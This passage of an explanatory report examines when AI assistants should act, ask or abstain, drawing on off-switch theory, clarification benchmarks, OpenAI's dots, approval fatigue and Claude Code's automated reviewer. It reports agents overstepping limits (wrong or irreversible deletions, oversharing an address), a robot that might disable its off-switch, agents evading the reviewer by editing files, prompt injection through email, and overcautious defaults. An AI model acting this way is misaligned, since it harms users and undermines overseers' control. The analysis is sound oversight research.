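They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options. π gives the probability that the person allows an action of value U. Its slope, π′, shows how strongly the person's answers depend on what the action is worth to them. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's responsiveness. The second term is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better without the person.

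A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and does worse if that person's judgment is imperfect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a person who first communicates a preference, and also finds that a robot will defer to someone with limited rationality only if it is uncertain. But adding uncertainty can make a robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

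The result depends on the robot aiming to benefit the person and having no other source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A shopping assistant that can search years of its user's email has such a source.

### Where the thresholds go wrong

Both analyses need p to be well calibrated, meaning that when the assistant estimates 98%, the user wants the action in about 98 of every 100 cases. If the true figure is 90, then with a loss of 4 the assistant still passes the threshold of 0.975 and acts, gaining 0.5 on average when a question would have gained 0.8. High thresholds give little protection against an overconfident estimate. With a loss of 40, an assistant that estimates 99.8% but is right 90% of the time loses 3.1 on average each time it acts.

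People also value the same outcome differently. One traveller would pay €40 to avoid a phone call to an airline, while another likes to check everything. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. These values still come from one person, so they leave out how a bad rebooking would affect the friend unless the traveller includes it.

The calculation treats each question separately, although the penalties add up. Thirty questions a day at 0.1 each cancel the benefit of three wanted actions, and the thirtieth probably annoys more than the first. If the penalty for another question increases to 0.4, the lower threshold rises to 0.4 and the upper one falls to 0.9, so an assistant that has already asked a lot should ask about fewer things. A standing rule can help because one answer covers many later cases. Timing also matters. Horvitz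 found that people reading longer emails wanted more time before an offer of help, and he built a delay into LookOut.

A question is useful only if the person reads it. If the user approves everything, the assistant takes the same actions as it would without asking, and each question adds a loss of 0.1. Suppose instead that a partly attentive user wrongly approves one in ten unwanted actions, each with a loss of 40, but never rejects a wanted one. The upper threshold, above which the assistant should act without asking, barely changes, from 0.9975 to 0.9972, but the lower threshold, below which it should do nothing, rises from 0.1 to 0.82. With a careless user, an assistant should often not propose a dangerous action at all, since each proposal gives the user a chance to approve it by mistake. Experiments on people are needed to measure how often real users make such mistakes.

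### Whether agents notice what they have not been told

An ideal assistant would ask when it lacks something it needs. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. In each task, three to five essential details are missing, vague or contradictory. For example, a task might require a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a simulated colleague, which supplied the missing detail if the question was specific enough and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

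Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it was given all the details, and 39.3% when it had to ask for them, the best result of the four models. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. In software engineering, Claude fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and the other three models scored below 9.4% when they had to ask.

These drops exaggerate the weakness, because the designers kept only tasks that agents almost always failed without help, and an agent that resolved three gaps out of four still failed. The share of gaps resolved is more informative. On database tasks, Claude's questions resolved 61.2% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex's resolved 14.0%. A little over half of each model's questions were relevant, so the models differed mainly in how many gaps they asked about.

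Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem, because most gaps became visible only once work had begun. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the task description, without database access, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, a travel assistant may discover only at the payment page that it does not know whether the traveller wants a checked bag.

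*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of missing information using newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. It tested 48 computer tasks, each in its complete form and in six incomplete or ambiguous versions, with five models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task within the rules in 76.5% of runs.

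| What was wrong with the instructions | Agent asked | Finished the task | Finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked most often when they did not know what to produce and least often when they did not know what was off limits. Not knowing what is off limits is more dangerous because the agent can still finish the task. The zero in the last row is harsh, since agents were judged against restrictions that were no longer in their instructions. A careful human assistant might have broken some of them too. But most agents also failed to ask when the restrictions were present but unclear.

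Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by substituting the results of runs with complete instructions. They estimated that success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but would reach only 3.2% when restrictions were missing, because so few agents asked.

The harness affected how often agents asked. Across the six versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Among those three, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of harness. If an assistant never asks, the cause may therefore be the product's design as much as the model.

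Both experiments involved mostly technical work. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) uses tasks in simulated apps, which are closer to a personal assistant's job. Its 516 tasks require agents to clear up missing details, report that a request is impossible or seek approval. The best system succeeded on 48.6% of them.

### Whether agents ask more when mistakes are worse

The upper threshold rises with the harm a mistake could do, so an agent should hesitate more before an action it cannot reverse. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this on tasks involved in running live software systems, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 instructions, varying how clearly each one stated the action and the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly to shared systems. The agents ran in isolated containers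 with the usual confirmation requests switched off.

Signs of wide or irreversible damage barely reduced how often the agents acted. In 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but the introduction gives it as a share of runs in which the agent acted, so the overall rate may be lower. Vague targets such as "the old one" caused most of the actions on wrong objects.

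The experiment ran with confirmations switched off, so it measured the agents' own judgement. The results support requiring approval for irreversible actions, because an agent that does not adjust to the stakes needs someone else to set its thresholds. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

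### Teaching agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when unsure does not seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose a training method that gives a model separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. Trinh and colleagues report that training improved a smaller model's questions and its success rate, and that the improvement carried over between database and software tasks.

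Another approach is for the agent to calculate whether a question is worth asking. *Value of Information* (2026) extends the comparison of asking and acting to open-ended questions. It defines the value of a question as the expected improvement in the agent's decision once it has the answer, and the agent asks only while that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however much uncertainty it removes. For example, an assistant that will book the only direct flight regardless of airline doesn't need to ask which airline the traveller prefers.

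*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides whether a clarifying question is worth asking. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each interpretation and estimates how much the answer would improve the agent's action. Users can set the penalty for asking questions. In one test, the penalty for a message was zero up to a set number of words and rose beyond it.

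In simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But the agent had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

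Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested what happens when users can correct an answer. On ambiguous factual questions, their agent then asked less, as the thresholds predict when mistakes are easy to fix. It also needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods compared. Ordinary reasoning models asked very little, and extra reasoning above a low setting did not make them ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer rather than deciding whether to ask.

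Language models played the users in these tests, and they reply to every question without getting tired. There is less evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls*, the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and asked roughly twice as many on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. Complex tasks probably contain more gaps, so it makes sense to ask more questions about them. But the number of questions does not show how many gaps the agent filled by guessing.

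## How today's personal assistants divide control

Companies that sell personal assistants let the model make only some of the decisions about when to ask the user. They can set limits that nobody can lift, require a person's approval for certain actions, and let users write rules for the rest. OpenAI does all three in dots, the always-on assistants it launched on 29 September 2026. Each dot works for one user, has its own browser and cloud computer, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

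Dots have several rivals. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* names Google's Gemini Spark and Muse, which Meta had released less than a month earlier. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) adds xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

OpenAI's previous assistant, described in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), used websites to carry out a request and prompted the user to log in. According to Ynetnews' *Your own AI personal assistant?*, it needed approval before any significant action. That arrangement depended on the user setting the task and staying nearby. A dot still seeks approval, but it can also look for unrequested work while its user is busy or asleep.

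### What a dot may do alone

Dots come with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask. Users can add standing rules through a setting called Custom Rules, which, according to Digital Trends, sorts actions into those the dot may perform independently, those that need approval and those it may never perform. Users can't set the rules for every action. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026) reports that critical ones, such as changing an account password, always require a person's direct involvement.

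| Action | May the dot do it alone? | Can the user change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Read connected apps when nobody has asked | Yes, in the sources the user has permitted | Yes, by disconnecting an app |
| Send messages or edit content during that research | No | No |
| Send messages or edit content during other work | It depends on the built-in rules | Yes, through Custom Rules |
| Change an account password | No, a person must take part | No |
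| Pay with ChatGPT Wallet | No, the user must approve each purchase | Not yet |

The first row may cover more than a new user expects. A dot uses the app connections its owner has already made, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* notes that dots share these permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex. Someone who linked an email account in the spring so that a chatbot could find one old message may have given a dot access to the whole inbox in the autumn. They gave that permission to a product that read mail only on request.

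### The forgotten invoice

Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* retells an example from OpenAI about a tester who forgot to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot noticed, prepared an invoice, and sent it after the tester approved it.

The dot only had to read to notice that an invoice was missing. The example doesn't specify what it read, but an email accepting the article, with no matching invoice, would have been enough. Preparing the invoice involved small decisions about the recipient, the amount and the payment date. Sending it was the first step that affected anyone else, and the dot waited for the tester before doing so.

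Under Baum and Laux's causal test, the tester was a gate, because the publication would have received nothing if the tester had never answered. But the dot had already chosen the task, the timing and the wording before the request for approval appeared. The tester could correct any of these or refuse.

The tester may also have had trouble checking the draft. Someone who forgot to send an invoice may also have forgotten the agreed fee, and would then have nothing to check the amount against. A dot could help by showing the email in which the editor agreed to the fee. Without that email, a tester who approves the invoice is also relying on the dot's reading of the correspondence.

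A Custom Rule could presumably let the dot send invoices by itself. The tester would then get paid sooner and answer fewer questions, but the dot might send a second bill to a client who had already paid through an agency, and the tester would learn of the mistake from the client.

### Why unprompted research is read-only

OpenAI uses the term "proactive research" for a dot's search for work nobody has requested. According to its help page, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, a dot doing this research can read permitted sources and save private notes. The research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through connected apps, or control a browser or computer. Neither Custom Rules nor the dot can lift these limits. If the dot finds something worth doing, the ordinary rules and safety checks apply to whatever it does next. Different rules therefore applied to noticing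 the invoice and to sending it.

The restriction fits Horvitz's thresholds, because an assistant starts with little evidence that the user wants an action they didn't request. An inbox may contain fifty things a person could do today, most of which they don't want to do.

Strangers can also email the user, and a malicious message might instruct the assistant to do something harmful, such as forward the user's bank statements. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* says that OpenAI's protections against such instructions reduce the risk without eliminating it. A research tool that can't send anything can't carry out the instruction immediately, even if the model accepts it as legitimate.

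Restricting an assistant's tools limits what it can do without relying on the model to follow instructions. Ji and colleagues' tests of coding agents showed how weak a limit is when it depends on the model's caution. OpenAI also had a recent reason to worry about this. CBS News reports that the day before the launch of dots, one of the company's safety executives said it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen slightly short on keeping to what it was authorised to do. Dots launched on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

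The help page's word "directly" is an important qualifier, because a note saved at night can shape a task the next morning. If the dot records a joke about never flying again as a preference, it may later leave flights out of a travel plan. Users could not view or edit individual memories at launch, according to Search Engine Journal, and disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had already saved from it. They could reset the dot, but that also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks. Tom's Guide reported in December that users still couldn't delete memories one at a time.

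Limiting an assistant to read-only access protects the user's accounts from unrequested changes much better than it protects privacy. Once the assistant has read a medical letter, the user can't undo that, and a friend who wrote to the user in confidence has no setting to control whether the assistant reads the message.

### When the software proposes the goal

On the Lisbon trip, the assistant had a part in every step except setting the goal. With proactive research, it can supply the goal too.

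Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports how Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, described the assistant at a TechCrunch conference in October. He said a dot regularly reviews what it knows about the user, earlier conversations and the sources it can reach. It then investigates how it could be more useful and makes a proposal. An engineer at a drone company told Embiricos that his dot had detected a service outage, analysed it and brought him the information to fix it before he had noticed the problem. An early version of Embiricos's own dot warned him about a meeting three minutes before it began.

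These proposals serve goals the person already had. The engineer wanted the service to work, and the tester in the invoice example wanted to be paid. Other proposals serve goals the user may not have had. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, one dot detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Another finds that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user may be glad of the money, but they may also have decided long ago that internet tariffs weren't worth an evening, and the proposal makes them reconsider that decision.

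As with the physician's steroid warning, the software can take the initiative on the refund and still leave the decision to the user, provided the user weighs the proposal. But it also affects which matters reach the user. A dot that reports the cheaper television and overlooks a lapsed home insurance policy has influenced the user's week, and the user cannot see the omission. The flight shortlist has the same problem, but here the software is also suggesting what the user might want.

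OpenAI also has a financial interest in a longer list of proposals. Infobae observes that proactive work uses more computing capacity and therefore more tokens, the units of text that a model processes and OpenAI charges for. Under the launch terms, conversations with a dot did not count towards a user's limits, but Digital Trends reports that tasks run through Codex or ChatGPT Work did. A user who accepts many proposals may therefore need a more expensive plan. Nothing suggests that OpenAI tunes the proposals for this purpose.

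On 29 October, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the spec requires a model to look for the purpose behind an instruction, but never to confuse its prediction of what the user wants with a decision the user has made. In the case of the forgotten invoice, even if a dot is nearly certain that the tester wants to be paid, it must still leave the decision to the tester. The spec doesn't show how often the models follow it.

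### Writing rules that hold

A standing rule has to work in cases its author didn't foresee, and the Model Spec includes several attempts to address this. Suppose a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and place the order if the user confirms the exception. Clubic reports that if the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask, because the rule wasn't meant to cover that kind of order.

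The rules for spending money are stricter. Before booking a business trip to London, the assistant must propose specific limits, in this case a budget of $4,000 and twenty-four hours to finish. It may not exceed them even when doing so would serve the user. For example, it can't book a flight that costs $50 too much but saves a night in a hotel unless the user changes the budget. This rules out some good outcomes to make the assistant predictable, which seems sensible while nobody can verify how well it judges the user's interests.

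Permission to act below a limit doesn't cover every case below it. For example, a user might let the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices of less than $5,000 without asking. The model should still stop if there is a problem with the bank details, because the user agreed to pay that supplier, not whoever owns the account.

Tom's Guide recommends rules that users can write for their dot. They can tell it that a budget is a spending limit and doesn't authorise a purchase. They can also tell it that approving one message doesn't approve later ones, and ask to see the exact wording and recipients each time. Before it cancels a service or deletes a file, they can have it explain whether they could reverse the action. The article warns that telling a dot to respect privacy doesn't restrict its access. A dot told to ignore medical emails can still open them unless the user disconnects the account.

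Users can misunderstand how much control a permission button gives an assistant. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace. Muse wrote a message template that included his home address for pickup. Robb expected it to check with him before sharing the address, but he had selected "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and Muse sent the message to everyone who made an offer. He first accused the agent of acting without permission, then later explained that he had given permission.

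Robb approved one message and, with the same click, gave up his chance to approve the rest. The two labels show how long the permission lasts but not how many strangers will read the message, which Robb needed to know. A prompt that stated the consequence ("send your address to anyone who makes an offer") would probably have stopped him.

Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, had a similar dispute with Meta. He found that the Muse app for Mac could read all his text messages, although he believed he had explicitly refused permission. David Singleton, a Meta executive, replied that message syncing is off unless the user turns it on. Aten answered that if he had turned it on unknowingly, the design was still bad. In Engadget's account, nobody established what he had clicked. Either way, the setting did not make clear to him what he had allowed.

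### Passwords and payments

An assistant that can log in as its user can do most of what the user can do, so password handling is an important part of control. ChatGPT agent prompted people to log in. A dot can use a saved password, and OpenAI says the underlying model never sees it, Engadget reports. By December, a dot could, with the user's approval, fill in a login from 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. Hiding the password protects it from a model that might leak it, but the action rules have to limit what the dot does once it has logged in.

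OpenAI added payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet. The user enters a card once. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user then reviews the items, the total and the chosen card before each purchase, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network issues a substitute card number, called a token, with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card. Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card's details. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) says that Muse also requires a security check before a purchase.

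The token makes a stolen number less useful, and the fingerprint shows that the cardholder, rather than a child with the phone, approved the payment. Neither shows whether the cardholder read the list of items, so someone in a hurry can still scan a thumb and buy a kettle with the wrong plug.

Tom's Guide notes that a dot can also bypass the Wallet by making approved purchases with cards the user has already saved on shops' websites. The biometric check applies only to Wallet payments, so the article recommends one spending rule that covers every payment method.

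The requirement to approve each purchase may not last. Dellinger's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet* quotes OpenAI's plan to let users delegate purchases entirely by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance. A budget would then authorise spending, an interpretation that *Tom's Guide* tells users to rule out. Users would write rules for purchases instead of approving each one. They would lose little by doing this for a weekly order of cat food, but a rule covering a category as wide as "travel" would allow a €290 ticket to the wrong city.

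So far few people buy anything through AI agents. Dellinger reports that Uber counted four rides and 500 food orders placed by agents in the last week of October, out of roughly 320 million rides and deliveries. In an American Bankers Association survey, 77% of respondents were concerned about letting an AI agent make payments for them. Few ordinary shoppers have therefore tested the payment controls in everyday use.

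### The dispute over defaults

OpenAI has faced two seemingly contradictory complaints about control. Embiricos said users had criticised the very conservative initial settings, which made dots ask for permission constantly, and that the company would adjust them. TechCrunch tested the product and found its privacy controls too coarse; for example, the app would not accept read-only access to cloud storage. Infobae, which relays both points, adds that Embiricos agreed OpenAI needed to build much finer controls.

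One complaint is about how often the dot asks before acting, and the other is about what the user can prevent it from accessing or changing. A product can get both wrong, and weak access controls may contribute to too many questions. If a user can't let a dot read a folder without also letting it change the files, the only remaining protection is for the dot to ask before each change. With read-only access, the dot could read the files freely but couldn't change them, so those questions would be unnecessary.

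OpenAI restricts its own research tools to reading, so it evidently considers read-only access useful, yet TechCrunch could not get the same restriction for a storage account. Asking for broad access at the start is convenient for the maker because the assistant can then do more kinds of work without sending the user back to the settings. TechCrunch also argued, in a comparison with Muse, that it is hard to separate the data an agent needs from the data its parent company wants.

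In December, OpenAI said that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. This is clearly an improvement when the second question is the same as the first, but Robb's case shows how it can go wrong. He thought he had approved a template, but the software treated that approval as permission to share his address. An assistant that asks less has to be better at judging how far an earlier approval extends, and users usually discover its interpretation only afterwards.

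### Seeing what the assistant is doing

A user can open a dot's cloud computer at any time and look at its screen to check on a task, but a dot may work for hours, and the user has to know when to look. The December update added a list to the dot's profile in the ChatGPT app. According to OpenAI, the list shows what is in progress across ChatGPT, Slack and text messages, and what the dot is watching in the background.

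The list makes supervision more practical because it covers work that started in different places. A user might mention a broken boiler in a text message, forget about it, and later find in the profile that the dot is still comparing plumbers. Still, the entry "comparing plumbers" doesn't show which ones the dot rejected or why. The screen shows those details but doesn't give an overview of the dot's work.

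Dots can also report to their users by message. At launch they could answer a voice call but not start one, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*, so an urgent question had to wait until the user saw the message. Tom's Guide suggests combining routine updates into one daily summary and asking the dot to interrupt only for a timely decision, an approaching deadline or an agreed threshold, such as a 20% price drop. This keeps the user's attention for the requests that need it, but the user learns about routine work at the end of the day, when some of it can no longer be changed.

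### When the person in the process is someone else

The user rarely has sole control over an assistant. In a company, an administrator can switch a dot's cloud browser, network access and computer use on or off separately, according to Search Engine Journal. An employee's Custom Rules apply only within what the administrator has left on.

Merchants can also stop an assistant's purchase. Engadget reports that Delta, United Airlines and Amazon don't allow agents to make purchases, and Help Net Security adds that other websites may block agents by accident or cancel legitimate orders as suspected fraud. A traveller can therefore approve a fare with a fingerprint and still not get a ticket, often because the merchant's software has rejected the purchase.

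Personal assistants also handle information about people who have no say in the process. Infobae reports that critics have objected to the profiles Muse compiles of its users' family and friends. Those people never chose Muse, and only the user's settings apply to them. The Model Spec is meant to limit the harm when information leaves the conversation. In one example, a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy.

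A maker could also have its own workers handle part of a task. Suppose an assistant phones a restaurant, fails to understand the answer and passes the call to a contractor, who finishes the booking. The system has a human in the loop, in Natarajan and colleagues' sense, but that human isn't the user. The contractor hears the user's name, the date and perhaps the reason for the dinner. If the restaurant offers nine o'clock instead of eight, the contractor may accept without checking with the user, whose rule about asking before any change was written for software.

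Such a worker might well handle the call better than the model, but the user can't take the worker into account without knowing about them. Somebody willing to let software read a message about a medical appointment may not want a stranger to read it, and a label such as "your assistant is making a call" could refer to either. Like Robb's consent to the template, the user's consent to the call is incomplete unless they know when a person may take over, what that person can see and whether that person can agree to anything.

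Some people prefer not to deal with someone else's AI agent. Embiricos told the TechCrunch audience that he never plans to meet with one, and he employs a human assistant because OpenAI's corporate partners would rather deal with a person.

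## How well people review requests for approval

Approving a purchase by fingerprint protects the cardholder only if they would notice a problem with it. Much of the evidence on whether people notice such problems comes from programming, where assistants may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people answer these requests and cited them as a reason to let software answer instead.

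### What approval rates show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99 of them. Anthropic therefore compares permission prompts with plans, in which Claude sets out how it intends to do a job before starting. Users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. But a plan describes the whole job, and a user may reject it because they prefer another approach, while a permission prompt shows one command and interrupts work already under way. The gap fits the idea that people stop reading prompts,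 but it would also appear if they read both carefully and had more objections to plans.

Users' settings are more telling. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code with permission checks switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

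Accident reports also show weak user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that it contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with agents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. Accident reports can't show how often prompts prevented accidents.

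Of 16 people questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that Robb's mistake with the message template was an ordinary one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide about permissions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. An assistant that asks less often because its user has always said yes may therefore be relying on approvals that the user never thought about.

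### One dangerous command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

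The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a separate AI check that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer stopped 800 that people had approved, and people stopped 6 that the reviewer allowed. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
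| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

One compromise would be to run a command only if both the person and the reviewer approve it. In this study, that would have blocked 943 commands and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Catching those six additional commands would have required people to keep answering every prompt.

People also did worse than usual on the commands that the software reviewer missed. They stopped 6 of those 116 commands, but would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. These commands were probably harder for anyone to spot.

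Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a wrong answer could not harm them. People might check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work, but less carefully when they have a deadline and nobody is evaluating them. The study can't show which effect is larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how any particular user would do.

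The commands were also obviously dangerous, so a person's knowledge of the project was unlikely to help much. If an agent proposes to delete "the old version" of a report, the user knows which version they meant, but the reviewer has to infer it from the conversation. People might add more than six catches in a thousand on requests like this.

### When asking stops being worthwhile

These rates change the earlier comparison of acting, asking and doing nothing. With a loss of 4 from an unwanted action, a penalty of 0.1 per question and a user who always answered correctly, asking was the best choice when the probability p that the user wanted the action was between 0.1 and 0.975. Suppose instead that the user approves every wanted action and stops only 13.6% of unwanted ones. The expected value of asking becomes

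0.9p + (1 − p)(−0.1 − 0.864 × 4) = 4.456p − 3.556

Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.798, and it beats acting, which is worth 5p − 4, when p is below 0.816, so asking is the best choice only when p is between about 0.80 and 0.82. The assistant should do nothing below that range and act without asking above it.

If the user stops fewer than 12.5% of unwanted actions, asking is never the best choice. Testers stopped 5% after 50 prompts. A product can cause this problem itself by asking so many minor questions that users have too little attention left for the important ones.

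This is only an illustration, because the 13.6% comes from coding commands. A person who is asked whether to send a message to their landlord may well read it properly.

### Software in the approver's place

Anthropic's alternative to constant prompts is auto mode, in which a reviewer checks actions before they run. It judges whether an action is destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own environment, and whether the user has authorised it. According to Anthropic, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the decision. Actions that only read files skip this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually reverse.

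When the reviewer blocks something, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By default, the reviewer never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer has become the gate for most risky actions, and the user is the gate only for cases that come back to them.

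Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, it announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode of interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by 12 November.

That extension goes beyond the published evidence, which Anthropic says concerns only Claude Code. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can take back an email that a client has already read. Much of a personal assistant's work also depends on social facts that are not in the request, such as who already knows about a pregnancy.

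### How strong Anthropic's case is

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity tested.

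The comparison between manual approval and auto mode does not show that manual approval causes more such harm, because sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* therefore goes too far in describing manual approval as more than twice as likely "to result in" it. Some users switch to manual approval for dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, cloud engineer Chad Kunsman says he leaves auto mode and checks each step himself when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, serious accidents would be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

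The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag an attempt that the reviewer then blocks, the session counts as a harmless auto-mode session and lowers the rate. The grader was also a model, so it may miss the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing and benefits when Claude works longer without stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the study of 1,053 testers. But the difference it found, 89% against 13.6%, is so large that bias in the set-up is unlikely to explain all of it, at least for blatant commands.

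The reviewer does less well when the danger is less obvious. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some work has not agreed to let Claude erase the work's history.

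In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in April on tasks that made the user's aim clear but left the target or extent of the action open. The reviewer missed most of the actions that went too far, partly because agents could get the same effect by editing project files, which the reviewer doesn't check. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. But everyday requests are often ambiguous too, as people rarely spell out limits.

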